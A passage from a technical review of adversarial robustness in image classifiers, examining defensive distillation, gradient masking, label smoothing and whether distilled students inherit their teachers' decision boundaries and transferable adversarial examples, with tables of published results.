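
The two-class example shows the consequences. The table assumes that the logit gap changes at a constant rate between the image and the boundary.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled at $T=100$, used at $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap at the image | 3 | 300 |
| Change in the gap per unit of input | 1 | 100 |
| $p(1-p)$ at the image | 0.045 | $5\times10^{-131}$ |
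| Slope of the probability at the image | 0.045 | $5\times10^{-129}$ |
| Distance to the boundary | 3 | 3 |
| Slope of the probability at the boundary | 0.25 | 25 |

The smallest positive number that fits the standard 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so a computer using that format stores the distilled network's slope as zero. Rounding can make the computed slope zero at a much smaller gap, because once the gap passes about 17, the computer stores $p$ as exactly 1. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, and an attack that follows the gradient cannot tell which way to change the input when the gradient is zero.

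But rescaling the logits does not move the boundary. An attacker who divides the logits by 100 gets back the left-hand column, including the useful slope of 0.045. This is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors the attacker is looking for.

The last row of the table fits poorly with the smoothing claim. The distilled network's probabilities are flatter than the ordinary network's around the image, but a hundred times steeper at the boundary. If "smooth" means a limit on how fast the output can change anywhere, the distilled network in this example is much less smooth. Ordinary networks already show a similar pattern. Carlini and Wagner measured an average loss gradient of about one millionth around the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. Defensive distillation exaggerates this difference until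 the softmax output changes almost abruptly at the boundary.

The original paper contains a sign of this. Papernot and colleagues reported the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence, counting misclassified images as zero. At a distillation temperature of 20, this average was 81.06% and accuracy was 81.39%. So the network's confidence on the images it classified correctly averaged about 99.6%, compared with roughly 89% at a temperature of 1. They interpreted the increase as a benefit.

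Papernot and McDaniel came to accept the diagnosis, writing in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that the defence destroys the gradients some attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error".

### Attacks that avoid the softmax

In their shorter paper, Carlini and Wagner made small repairs to JSMA. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, simplified the score that ranks the pixels, and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. On an MNIST network distilled at $T=100$, the repaired attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They noted that the comparison was a little unfair, since they had tuned the attack to beat distillation.

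Their longer paper introduced a stronger attack, which is still a common test. It looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the target class $t$ is behind the leading class, and it drops to zero when $t$ catches up. The attack works on the logits, so rounding in the softmax can't affect it. The attacker also searches for a suitable $c$ for each image, so the size of the logits makes little difference. Other versions of the attack limit the L-infinity size of the change or the number of pixels changed.

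All three versions succeeded on 100% of the images, with or without distillation, but the size of the change they needed differed. The table gives averages for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity size | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
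| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This is fair as a judgment about security, because an L2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each colour value by less than 3 steps out of 255, which nobody would notice. But the attack needed larger changes against the distilled network in all six comparisons, and on CIFAR-10 the L2 distance rose by about 80%, which suggests that distillation does move the boundary.

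The cause of the increase is unclear. Carlini and Wagner don't report how much the distance varies across repeated training runs, so some of the increase may be chance. On MNIST they also distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and average distance, which is effectively none. High temperature therefore doesn't explain the extra distance on MNIST, though soft labels or the second round of training still could. They report no such test on CIFAR-10, where the increase was larger. An attack also gives only an upper limit on the margin, because it may miss a closer adversarial example.

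Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled network with high-confidence adversarial examples built on an ordinary network. This attack needs no gradients from the distilled network.

### Failures that large logits don't explain

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) tested the defence on MNIST against the one-step attack FGSM, which could change each pixel by at most 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at $T=100$.

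Vanishing gradients would account for this, but then dividing the logits by $T$ should have fixed the attack. Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM still failed after the division and that they could not explain why. If the distilled network were an ordinary network with its logits multiplied by 100, the division would have restored the attack completely, so the two networks must differ in some other way.

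Large logits alone can't make the original form of JSMA fail, though Carlini and Wagner also attribute this failure to them. This form uses logits instead of probabilities and ranks pairs of pixels by the product of two sums of logit slopes. Multiplying every logit by 100 therefore multiplies every product by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The distilled network's logits may bend more between the image and the boundary, which would make the gradient at the image a poor guide for a long step. Nobody in this exchange tested that. In any case, FGSM is a weak attack, so its failure is weak evidence of where the boundary is. When Carlini and Wagner used it to target a randomly chosen wrong class on their ordinary MNIST network, it succeeded only 42% of the time, even though they tried many step sizes.

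Katzir and Elovici (*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, 2019) explained why some simple attacks get past defensive distillation without any rescaling. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the rest. An untargeted attack is meant to raise the loss on the true class, but it stalls on a distilled network because this slope is about $1-1=0$. A targeted attack is meant to lower the loss on a chosen wrong class, for which the slope is about $0-1=-1$, the largest possible magnitude.

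They trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart and distilled it at $T=30$. Untargeted FGSM mostly failed and targeted FGSM succeeded. With only two classes, moving away from one means moving towards the other, and FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient, so with exact arithmetic the two attacks would produce the same altered image. The difference in their results can only come from rounding.

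Two of Katzir and Elovici's claims go beyond their evidence. They call defensive distillation highly effective against untargeted attacks, but this holds only if the attacker does not rescale the logits. They also conclude that blocking targeted attacks would require a network that cannot learn, yet adversarially trained networks do learn and still resist many targeted attacks. Their analysis also doesn't solve Carlini and Wagner's puzzle, since neither kind of gradient vanishes after rescaling.

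Their most useful result for the smoothing claim is a control experiment in which they trained a single network at a high temperature on ordinary labels, with no teacher, and then set its temperature to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as one that had gone through the full procedure. Papernot and colleagues' own results at $T=1$ show that soft labels give almost no protection without the high temperature, so the apparent robustness comes mostly from the temperature rather than from anything the student learned from the teacher.

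This also limits what we can infer about ordinary distillation from defensive distillation. A teacher trained at $T=1$ has logits of ordinary size, and so will a student that matches them at $T=4$. The student's gradients should not vanish, so it gets neither the protection Papernot and colleagues reported nor the masking Carlini and Wagner exposed. Papers that cite defensive distillation as a reason to expect robust students rely on an effect that their own students probably don't have.

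In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel revised the defence and dropped the high temperature. The teacher now processes each training image about 20 times with a random selection of its neurons switched off, and the spread of its logits measures its uncertainty. The soft label divides the probability between the correct class and an extra "outlier" class, which gets a larger share when the teacher is less certain. On MNIST, the student correctly classified or flagged a large share of the images that FGSM and JSMA had altered by less than 4 in L2 distance. An attack of Carlini and Wagner's type still succeeded at some settings, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.41% to 97.28%. This defence doesn't test whether ordinary soft labels smooth a classifier, because its soft labels contain nothing about which classes resemble each other and part of its protection comes from rejecting suspicious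 inputs.

### Label smoothing under attack

Label smoothing is a useful comparison because it also uses soft labels but makes the logits smaller, whereas defensive distillation makes them larger. Papernot and colleagues tried it on MNIST, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time, compared with about 1% for the distilled network. They attributed the difference to the teacher's information about which classes are similar, which label smoothing does not provide. Logit size is a simpler explanation. With targets of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, the ideal logit gap is about 4.5, which is far too small for the gradients to vanish.

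Others were more hopeful. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, proved that training with label smoothing is the same as training on ordinary labels with a penalty on the logit gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\Big(z_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y} z_k\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ is the share of probability taken from the correct class $y$. They tested standard label smoothing and three variants against four attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and reported that smoothed networks were always more robust than ordinary ones. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.05 was 25.4% at $\alpha=0.005$ and 38.9% at $\alpha=0.4$. With a limit of 0.2, accuracy at every setting was close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

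Their explanation has the same flaw as the original argument for defensive distillation. They say that an attack of size $\epsilon$ works if

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{1}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

and that label smoothing helps by making the bottom of the fraction smaller. But the top of the fraction should be the logit gap, as in the formula for the margin, and their own theorem shows that label smoothing penalises that gap. Smaller gradients are evidence of a larger margin only if the gap doesn't shrink with them.

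The tests were also weaker than they appear. Goibert and Dohmatob say in a footnote that they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for too few steps in two set-ups, a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on SVHN, and that more steps would have broken the models.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, gave the idea a much harder test. They trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with extreme smoothing, setting the target to 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for every other class. They chose this setting because it gave the best results against PGD, under which an ordinary network scored 0%. The table compares the accuracy of the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one when attacks can change each pixel by at most 8/255.

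| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD aimed at different classes in turn | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples built on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Three results suggest that label smoothing masks gradients. First, it beats adversarial training by more than 20 points under standard PGD, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but better-designed versions of the attack reduce the smoothed network's accuracy under attack to nearly zero and hardly affect the adversarially trained network. Second, 20 steps of standard PGD damage the smoothed network less than the single step of FGSM. Third, adversarial examples made using only an ordinary network damage the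 smoothed network far more than standard PGD with full access to it.

The gradients do not vanish here as they do in defensive distillation. The attack seems to get stuck when it follows them, since starting somewhere else or taking longer steps makes it much more successful. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, the smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the search began at the original image and 8.49% when it began at a black one. Fu and colleagues say they did not find the underlying reason.

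Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, found the same effect with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute and uses FGSM examples that start from a large random change. Without label smoothing, their CIFAR-10 network scored 0% under PGD. Increasing only the smoothing raised its score to about 75%. When they trained on examples from a ten-step attack instead, label smoothing had much less of this effect.

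They suggest that label smoothing does smooth the loss, but only in a small neighbourhood around the training data, and that large regions of adversarial examples remain beyond it. If they are right, a network can be truly smooth at every input where someone is likely to measure it and still have a decision boundary close enough for an attacker to reach.

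## Is a distilled student's decision boundary flatter, or a copy of the teacher's?

Ordinary distillation, at temperatures of about 1 to 5, should avoid the vanishing gradients of defensive distillation because the student's logits stay close to normal size. The student's decision boundary could still be flatter than an independently trained student's, or it could be more like the teacher's, including any roughness. The evidence for copying is stronger, although most students copy their teachers only in part.

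### Flat minima

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) found in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* that a student can learn less from a very large teacher than from a medium-sized one. They therefore trained an "assistant" network of intermediate size on the teacher's outputs, then used it to teach the student. On CIFAR-100, a student with two convolutional layers reached 41.09% accuracy without a teacher, 44.57% with a ten-layer teacher, and 44.92% with a four-layer assistant between the two.

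To explain the gain, Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted the loss surface around the student trained by each of the three methods. They shifted the trained weights by varying amounts in two random directions and drew the loss at each point as a height. They describe the surface as flatter for the student trained through the assistant, but don't make the same claim for the student trained by ordinary distillation. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether flat minima are related to generalisation.

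Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *DOT*, claim that ordinary distillation leads to flatter minima. They plotted the loss on the true labels for two students, an 8-layer residual network with a 32-layer teacher on CIFAR-100 and the small network MobileNetV2 with an 18-layer teacher on TinyImageNet. In both cases, the surface looked flatter around the distilled student than around the independent one. It looked flatter still with their own training method, which carries over more of the distillation loss's past gradients from one step to the next. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.50% for the independent student, 73.33% with ordinary distillation and 75.12% with the new method.

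These plots show how the loss responds to changes in the weights, and two classifiers can have the same boundary even if one has a flatter plot. Suppose a classifier has a single input $x$ and a logit gap of $s(x-1)$, so its boundary is at $x=1$ whatever the value of $s$. Halving the weight on $x$ while keeping the constant fixed raises the loss on a training example at $x=1.5$ from 0.31 to 0.97 when $s=2$, and from almost zero to 5.0 when $s=20$. The classifier with $s=2$ is at a much flatter point only because its logits are smaller. Zhao and colleagues also found that distilled students had a higher training loss on the true labels than independent ones. Smaller logits could produce both results, though the paper doesn't test this.

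Flatness in the weights does have some connection to the inputs. The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and

$$W(x+\delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x$$

so changing the input by $\delta$ has the same effect on that image as a particular change to the weights. If no small change to the weights could raise the loss on an image, no small change to the image could either. But the plots show only two random directions, and the loss is an average over many images, whereas an attacker looks for the worst direction for one image. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 784 pixels, moving every pixel by 0.1 in its harmful direction shifts the score by about 3.9, but moving each one in a random direction typically shifts it by only 0.14. Mirzadeh and colleagues connect flat minima with robustness to noisy inputs, which is the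 random case.

One could test the smoothing claim directly by training distilled and independent students from the same starting weights, then comparing their margins, boundary curvature and input gradients on the same images. Carlini and Wagner made a similar kind of measurement with their attack distances, but for defensive distillation. Ojha and colleagues made a related comparison for ordinary distillation, using colour changes instead of attacks.

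The researchers trained a 50-layer teacher on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They trained its 18-layer students without these alterations. They then altered the colours of 50,000 test photographs and counted how often each network's answer stayed the same. The figure was 92.5% for the teacher, 71.3% for an independent student and 82.1% for a student trained on the teacher's soft labels, so the distilled student was clearly less sensitive to colour. When the teacher had not been trained on altered colours, however, the distilled students' figures were considerably lower. If soft labels made a student less sensitive to its input in general, distilling from that teacher should have worked about as well. Most of the first distilled student's insensitivity therefore seems to have come from its particular teacher.

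### Recovering a linear teacher

Ojha and colleagues explain such results by arguing that a teacher's probabilities contain information about where its boundary is. Their argument is exact for linear classifiers. Suppose the teacher computes a score $z = w^\top x + b$ from an input with $m$ numbers and chooses a class by the sign of $z$. A student with an ordinary label learns only which side of the boundary the input is on. A student with the teacher's probability $p$ can work out the score itself, since $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each training input then gives one equation in the student's unknown weights and constant:

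$$w_s^\top x_i + b_s = z_i$$

There are $m+1$ unknowns, so $m+1$ suitable inputs determine them, and the solution is the teacher's own weights and constant. The inputs are suitable if they don't all lie on one line in two dimensions, one plane in three dimensions, and so on. Ojha and colleagues instead require the inputs to be linearly independent, which is impossible for $m+1$ vectors in $m$ dimensions.

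For example, take a teacher with the score $2x_1 + x_2 - 2$ and three training points:

| Point | Teacher's score | Ordinary label | Equation from the score | Condition from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | − | $b = -2$ | $b < 0$ |
| (2, 0) | 2 | + | $2w_1 + b = 2$ | $2w_1 + b > 0$ |
| (0, 3) | 1 | + | $3w_2 + b = 1$ | $3w_2 + b > 0$ |

The equations give $b=-2$, $w_1=2$ and $w_2=1$, which are the teacher's parameters. The label conditions allow infinitely many classifiers, including $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. This classifier gives the same labels as the teacher on all three training points but not at (0.4, 0.8), where the teacher's score is −0.4 and this classifier's is 0.2. If the third point were (1, 0) instead of (0, 3), all three points would lie on one line and even the teacher's scores would not determine $w_2$.

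This argument does not fully carry over to deep networks, for two reasons. First, in a linear model, dividing the score by the length of $w$ gives the distance to the boundary. For example, the point (0, 0) is $2/\sqrt5$, or about 0.89, from the teacher's boundary. In a deep network, the score changes faster in some places than in others, so two images with the same probabilities can be at very different distances from the boundary. Second, deep networks have so many weights that many different functions can match the teacher on every training image. The argument still makes copying plausible, but only experiments can show how closely a deep student copies the teacher's boundary.

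### How much of the boundary do students copy?

In 2022, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues introduced a way to compare two networks' decision boundaries in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*. They pick three images at random and take the plane that passes through them. Most points on this plane are blends of the three images. Both networks classify 2,500 of these points, and the score is the share of points on which they agree, averaged over 500 sets of three images.

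Two networks can score highly on similarity even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. On CIFAR-10, two 18-layer residual networks with different random starting weights scored 83.74%, and two vision transformers scored 75.13%. A distilled student's high score is therefore evidence of copying only if it exceeds the score of a suitable control. Somepalli and colleagues used a control with the student's architecture and starting weights but trained it without a teacher. The distilled student was closer to the teacher than the control was in almost every combination of architectures they tried.

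They also tried an optimiser designed to find flat minima. It raised the score for two residual networks from 83.74% to 87.22%, so flatness in the weights can go with a measurable change in the boundary. It hardly changed the score for vision transformers. A higher score means that the boundary is more repeatable from one training run to the next, not that it is flatter or farther from the images.

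Ojha and colleagues used the same method, with 50 sets of three images, to test whether the copying extends to images unlike the student's training data. They trained the teacher on three versions of MNIST: the original grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of photographs. They trained students with the same architecture on only the original digits. The table gives each student's overlap with the teacher.

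| Images | Independent | Soft labels | Feature matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

Feature matching trains the student to reproduce one of the teacher's internal layers. Contrastive distillation trains the student so that its features for an image are close to the teacher's features for the same image and far from the teacher's features for images of other classes. On the original digits, distillation hardly changes the overlap, and the contrastive student is slightly further from the teacher than the independent student is. On coloured digits, which none of the students had seen, soft labels raise the overlap from 0.416 to 0.671.

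Part of this increase must come from accuracy. The students trained with soft labels or feature matching were also much better at recognising the digits on new backgrounds, and two networks that both give the right answer agree whether or not one has copied the other. The method is also limited for studying attacks, because a plane through three random images mostly covers the space between images, while an adversarial example lies very close to one image, in a direction that such a plane will almost never contain. Two networks could overlap on 93% of the plane and still have quite different margins.

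### Students that fail to match their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured agreement, the share of test images on which the teacher and student choose the same class. In an easy case, they trained a small teacher network on only 200 MNIST digits, which reached about 85% accuracy. They then trained a student of the same architecture on the teacher's outputs for the full MNIST training set and a large collection of similar images. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits, so it must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

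The result was very different for a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. A student with the teacher's architecture agreed with it on less than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training data. With less data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it could not have been a perfect copy. As the data grew, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate.

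Agreement figures also need a control for accuracy. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of images, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. They therefore compared each student with students of a second, independently trained teacher. The second teacher's students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

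The main obstacle seems to be training. In a simplified experiment with 20-layer networks, the student matched the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, since the student could have had the teacher's weights. When the student started from a blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones, it reached nearly 100% agreement. When it started with 25% teacher weights or less, it settled on a different and worse solution. So the linear argument fails here because the student doesn't satisfy the equations even on its own training data.

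Later studies differ on whether students that copy their teachers more closely perform better. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a student's gain in accuracy correlated strongly with its gain in agreement with a teacher of the same architecture. This held across several datasets and amounts of data, though agreement never reached 100%. For language models on reasoning tasks, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems. Either way, a rise in accuracy alone does not show that a student has copied its teacher's boundary.

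### Copied errors

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested for copying with two controls, one trained from the same starting weights on ordinary labels and the other trained on the uniform targets described earlier. The table gives the share of test predictions that differed from the teacher's. The soft part of the loss had a weight of 0.9 for the distilled students and 0.1 for the uniform targets. These settings came closest to the teacher or tied for closest.

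| Experiment | Ordinary labels | Uniform targets | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, same architecture | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| TinyImageNet, same architecture | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet with altered training images | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 26.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% |
| SpeechCommands, same architecture | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| TinyShakespeare, same architecture | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
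| TinyShakespeare, smaller student | 25.2% | 25.2% | 21.4% |

Distillation makes almost no difference in the first two rows and a clear difference in the others, probably because the teachers' soft labels differ from the ordinary labels by different amounts. In the two TinyImageNet rows, the first teacher's soft labels were almost the same as the ordinary ones, so the student had very little to copy. Random alterations to the training images raised the teacher's training loss from 0.0014 to 0.67. Its outputs then differed from the labels, and the distilled student became noticeably more like it. Uniform targets had no comparable effect, so softening the labels alone doesn't explain the similarity.

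A higher temperature should help by making small probabilities count for more, and Stanton and colleagues did get closer copies at a temperature of 4 than at 1. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the reverse. With the smaller TinyShakespeare student, disagreement with the teacher rose from 21.4% at a temperature of 1 to 24.5% at 4. The loss may explain the difference. The formula that Mason-Williams and colleagues print omits the factor $T^2$, although a later passage in their paper refers to it. Without that factor, the teacher's part of the loss would be roughly 16 times weaker at a temperature of 4, and the true labels would dominate.

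The students' agreement with the teacher rose most on the teacher's errors. For TinyShakespeare with the same architecture, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong but by only about 2 where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation favours the transfer of errors. Some of this imbalance is expected, because the controls already mostly agree with the teacher where it is right, so agreement has less room to rise. But shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, since accurate models agree on correct answers without copying each other.

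The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced every "the" in a teacher's training text with "tha". They then distilled the teacher into students and counted how each network continued "th".

| Network | Continued with "a" | Continued with "e" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Student with ordinary labels | 106 | 665 |
| Distilled, teacher weight 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
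| Distilled, teacher weight 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Distilled, teacher weight 0.9 | 436 | 344 |
| Uniform targets, weight 0.9 | 127 | 826 |

The paper says that "tha" never occurs naturally in the text, but the controls' 106 cases probably come from words such as "that". The student with a teacher weight of 0.9 copied the error almost completely, and the one with a weight of 0.1 didn't copy it at all. Since the error was artificial and the controls didn't make it, the student can only have got it from the teacher. This shows that soft labels can pass on a specific fault, but the experiment is weak evidence about the shape of an image classifier's boundary because it used a language model choosing letters.

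### What a copied boundary inherits

If a student copies its teacher exactly, it has the same margins, curvature and adversarial examples. Suppose the teacher is the earlier linear classifier B, which relies on one informative pixel but also gives a small weight to 784 others. For an image with a score of 1, an attacker can change B's answer by moving every pixel by about 0.025, and a student that learns B's weights has the same weakness. A student that used only the informative pixel, like classifier A, would keep the same answer until the change reached 1.

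Which of the teacher's weights the student learns depends on its training data. If the 784 pixels vary even slightly from image to image, the student can learn all of their weights from the teacher's scores, given enough images. If those pixels are always zero in training, gradient descent leaves their weights at their initial values. A student that started with those weights at zero would be far more robust than its teacher, but only because it had not learned the weights that an attacker would exploit.

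Some researchers have tried to make the copy more exact near the boundary, where there are few training images. In 2018, Heo and colleagues proposed distilling the teacher on adversarial examples that lie close to its boundary, and others also match the teacher's input gradients. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, an 8-layer residual student reached 86.02% accuracy when trained alone, 86.66% with ordinary distillation and 87.32% with Heo and colleagues' method. For a 14-layer student, the figures were 89.11%, 89.75% and 90.34%. The extra information about the boundary seems to improve accuracy, but if the method works as intended, the student's boundary will be as close to the images as the teacher's.

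An incomplete copy of the teacher might be smoother than the original, and smaller students copy less. When Mason-Williams and colleagues widened a TinyShakespeare student from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width, the extra agreement on the teacher's errors grew more than fivefold, while the extra agreement on its correct answers grew 2.4 times.

A student might also avoid copying some of the roughness that wrong labels cause in its teacher's boundary. Somepalli and colleagues trained residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. When a network was just wide enough to fit most of the training data, its class regions broke into many small fragments. Much wider networks had smoother regions. In Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment with similar label noise, the distilled student was more than four points more accurate than its teacher, so it can't have copied all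 of the teacher's errors. Its boundary may well have been simpler, but higher accuracy on unaltered images doesn't show that the boundary was farther from those images.

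## Do adversarial examples transfer less between a teacher and its student?

In most controlled comparisons, adversarial examples transfer more between a teacher and its student. A smoother decision boundary should make the student harder to fool in general, but copying the teacher should also give it the teacher's particular weaknesses, which would increase transfer.

A linear example shows how the two effects compete. Suppose that the teacher and the student each compute a weighted sum of 784 pixels, that every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and that the student gives an image a score of 1. An attacker who can see only the teacher moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the teacher's score. Each pixel on which the two networks' weights have the same sign lowers the student's score by 0.005, and each of the others raises it by 0.005. If the signs match on a share $p$ of the pixels,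 the student's score falls by

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 784 \times (2p-1) = 3.92\,(2p-1)$$

At $p=0.6$ the student's score falls by 0.78 and its answer doesn't change. At $p=0.7$ the score falls by 1.57 and the attack transfers. The threshold is about $p=0.63$. If smoothing halved the student's weights but left its score at 1, the threshold would rise to about $p=0.76$. Distillation could therefore reduce transfer by shrinking the student's weights or increase it by aligning them with the teacher's, and measurement is needed to tell which effect is larger.

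### Attacks built on the teacher

Ojha and colleagues ran the most direct test. They attacked each teacher on 5,000 random ImageNet test images with five steps of iterative FGSM, which recomputes the gradient after each step. About 85% to 87% of the altered images changed the teacher's answer, and they tried only these on the students. They repeated the test on CIFAR-100.

The table gives the share of these images that fooled each student. The soft-label students were trained at a temperature of 4. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All the other networks are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image.

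| Teacher and student | Independent | Soft labels | Feature matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 to VGG-11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 to ResNet-18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT to ResNet-18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 to ShuffleNetV1 | 31.2% | 48.6% | 62.6% | 49.4% |
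| CIFAR-100, VGG-13 to VGG-8 | 42.4% | 51.9% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 to MobileNetV2 | 36.6% | 43.3% | 43.9% | 46.1% |

All three distillation methods raised the transfer rate in all six pairs with a convolutional teacher. Soft labels raised it by 7 to 17 percentage points. The ImageNet figures are averages over only two students per method, and the two ResNet-18 students trained on soft labels averaged 52.0% with a spread of 2.4 points. But the spread was below one point in the two VGG-19 pairs.

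Much of the transfer does not depend on distillation. The ResNet-50 teacher's adversarial examples fooled an independent ResNet-18 44.2% of the time, and distillation added 4 to 8 percentage points. This increase is surprising because the distilled student is trained only on the teacher's responses to ordinary photographs, without adversarial examples or the teacher's gradients. The linear argument for copying offers an explanation. A linear student recovers the teacher's weights from its scores, and the attacker's directions depend on those same weights.

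Differences in accuracy don't explain the rise in the fooling rate. The distilled students were slightly more accurate than the independent ones on unaltered photographs (70.98% against 70.04% for ResNet-18 with soft labels), so ordinary errors would have raised the independent students' rate more. In any case, Ojha and colleagues probably counted changes in a student's answer rather than all of its errors. An independent ResNet-18 gets about 30% of unaltered photographs wrong, yet the fooling rate of the transformer's examples on it was only 21.9%.

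The researchers also chose loss weights that gave distilled students no real advantage in accuracy. The independent ResNet-18 scored 70.03%, and the distilled ones scored between 69.23% and 70.05%. The teacher's adversarial examples still fooled the distilled students more often than the independent model. Distillation can therefore pass on a teacher's weaknesses even when it doesn't improve the student's accuracy.

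### The control with an unrelated network

Distillation might have caused the rise by making students easier to fool with any adversarial example, regardless of which model was used to build it. To check this, Ojha and colleagues attacked the VGG-11 students from the experiment above with images built on a ResNet-18 that had played no part in the students' training.

| Network used to build the attack | Independent | Soft labels | Feature matching | Contrastive |
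|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, the teacher | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-18, unrelated | 69.0% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.6% |

The distilled students' transfer rates were 7 to 17 points higher than the independent student's with the teacher, but only 1.5 to 1.7 points higher with the unrelated network. The spread between students was 0.5 to 0.9 points, so the smaller difference may be chance. Most of the rise therefore comes from weaknesses that the student shares with its teacher.

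The control also helps gauge the size of the inherited weakness. Attacks from the unrelated ResNet-18 transferred better to the independent VGG-11 than attacks from the teacher did, at 69.0% against 62.3%. Against the student distilled with soft labels, the two sources worked equally well, so an attacker would have gained nothing by using the teacher instead of the ResNet-18. Against the student trained with feature matching, the teacher was clearly the better source.

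This control covers only one teacher–student pair and one outside network, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiment. The result also counts against the smoothing claim. A generally smoother student should have resisted the unrelated attack better than the independent student did, but none of the three distilled students did.

### A transformer teacher

The exception in the main experiment is the transformer teacher with a convolutional student. Soft labels changed the fooling rate from 21.9% to 21.6%, well within the spread, and the other two methods raised it by about 1.5 points. The student's accuracy improved slightly, so it had learned something from the teacher, but it apparently didn't acquire the teacher's vulnerabilities to adversarial examples.

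A weak distillation signal does not explain this result. This student's loss weighted the true labels at 1.0 and the soft labels at 0.2. The ResNet-18 with a VGG-19 teacher used weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so soft labels had relatively less influence on it, yet its fooling rate rose by almost 7 points.

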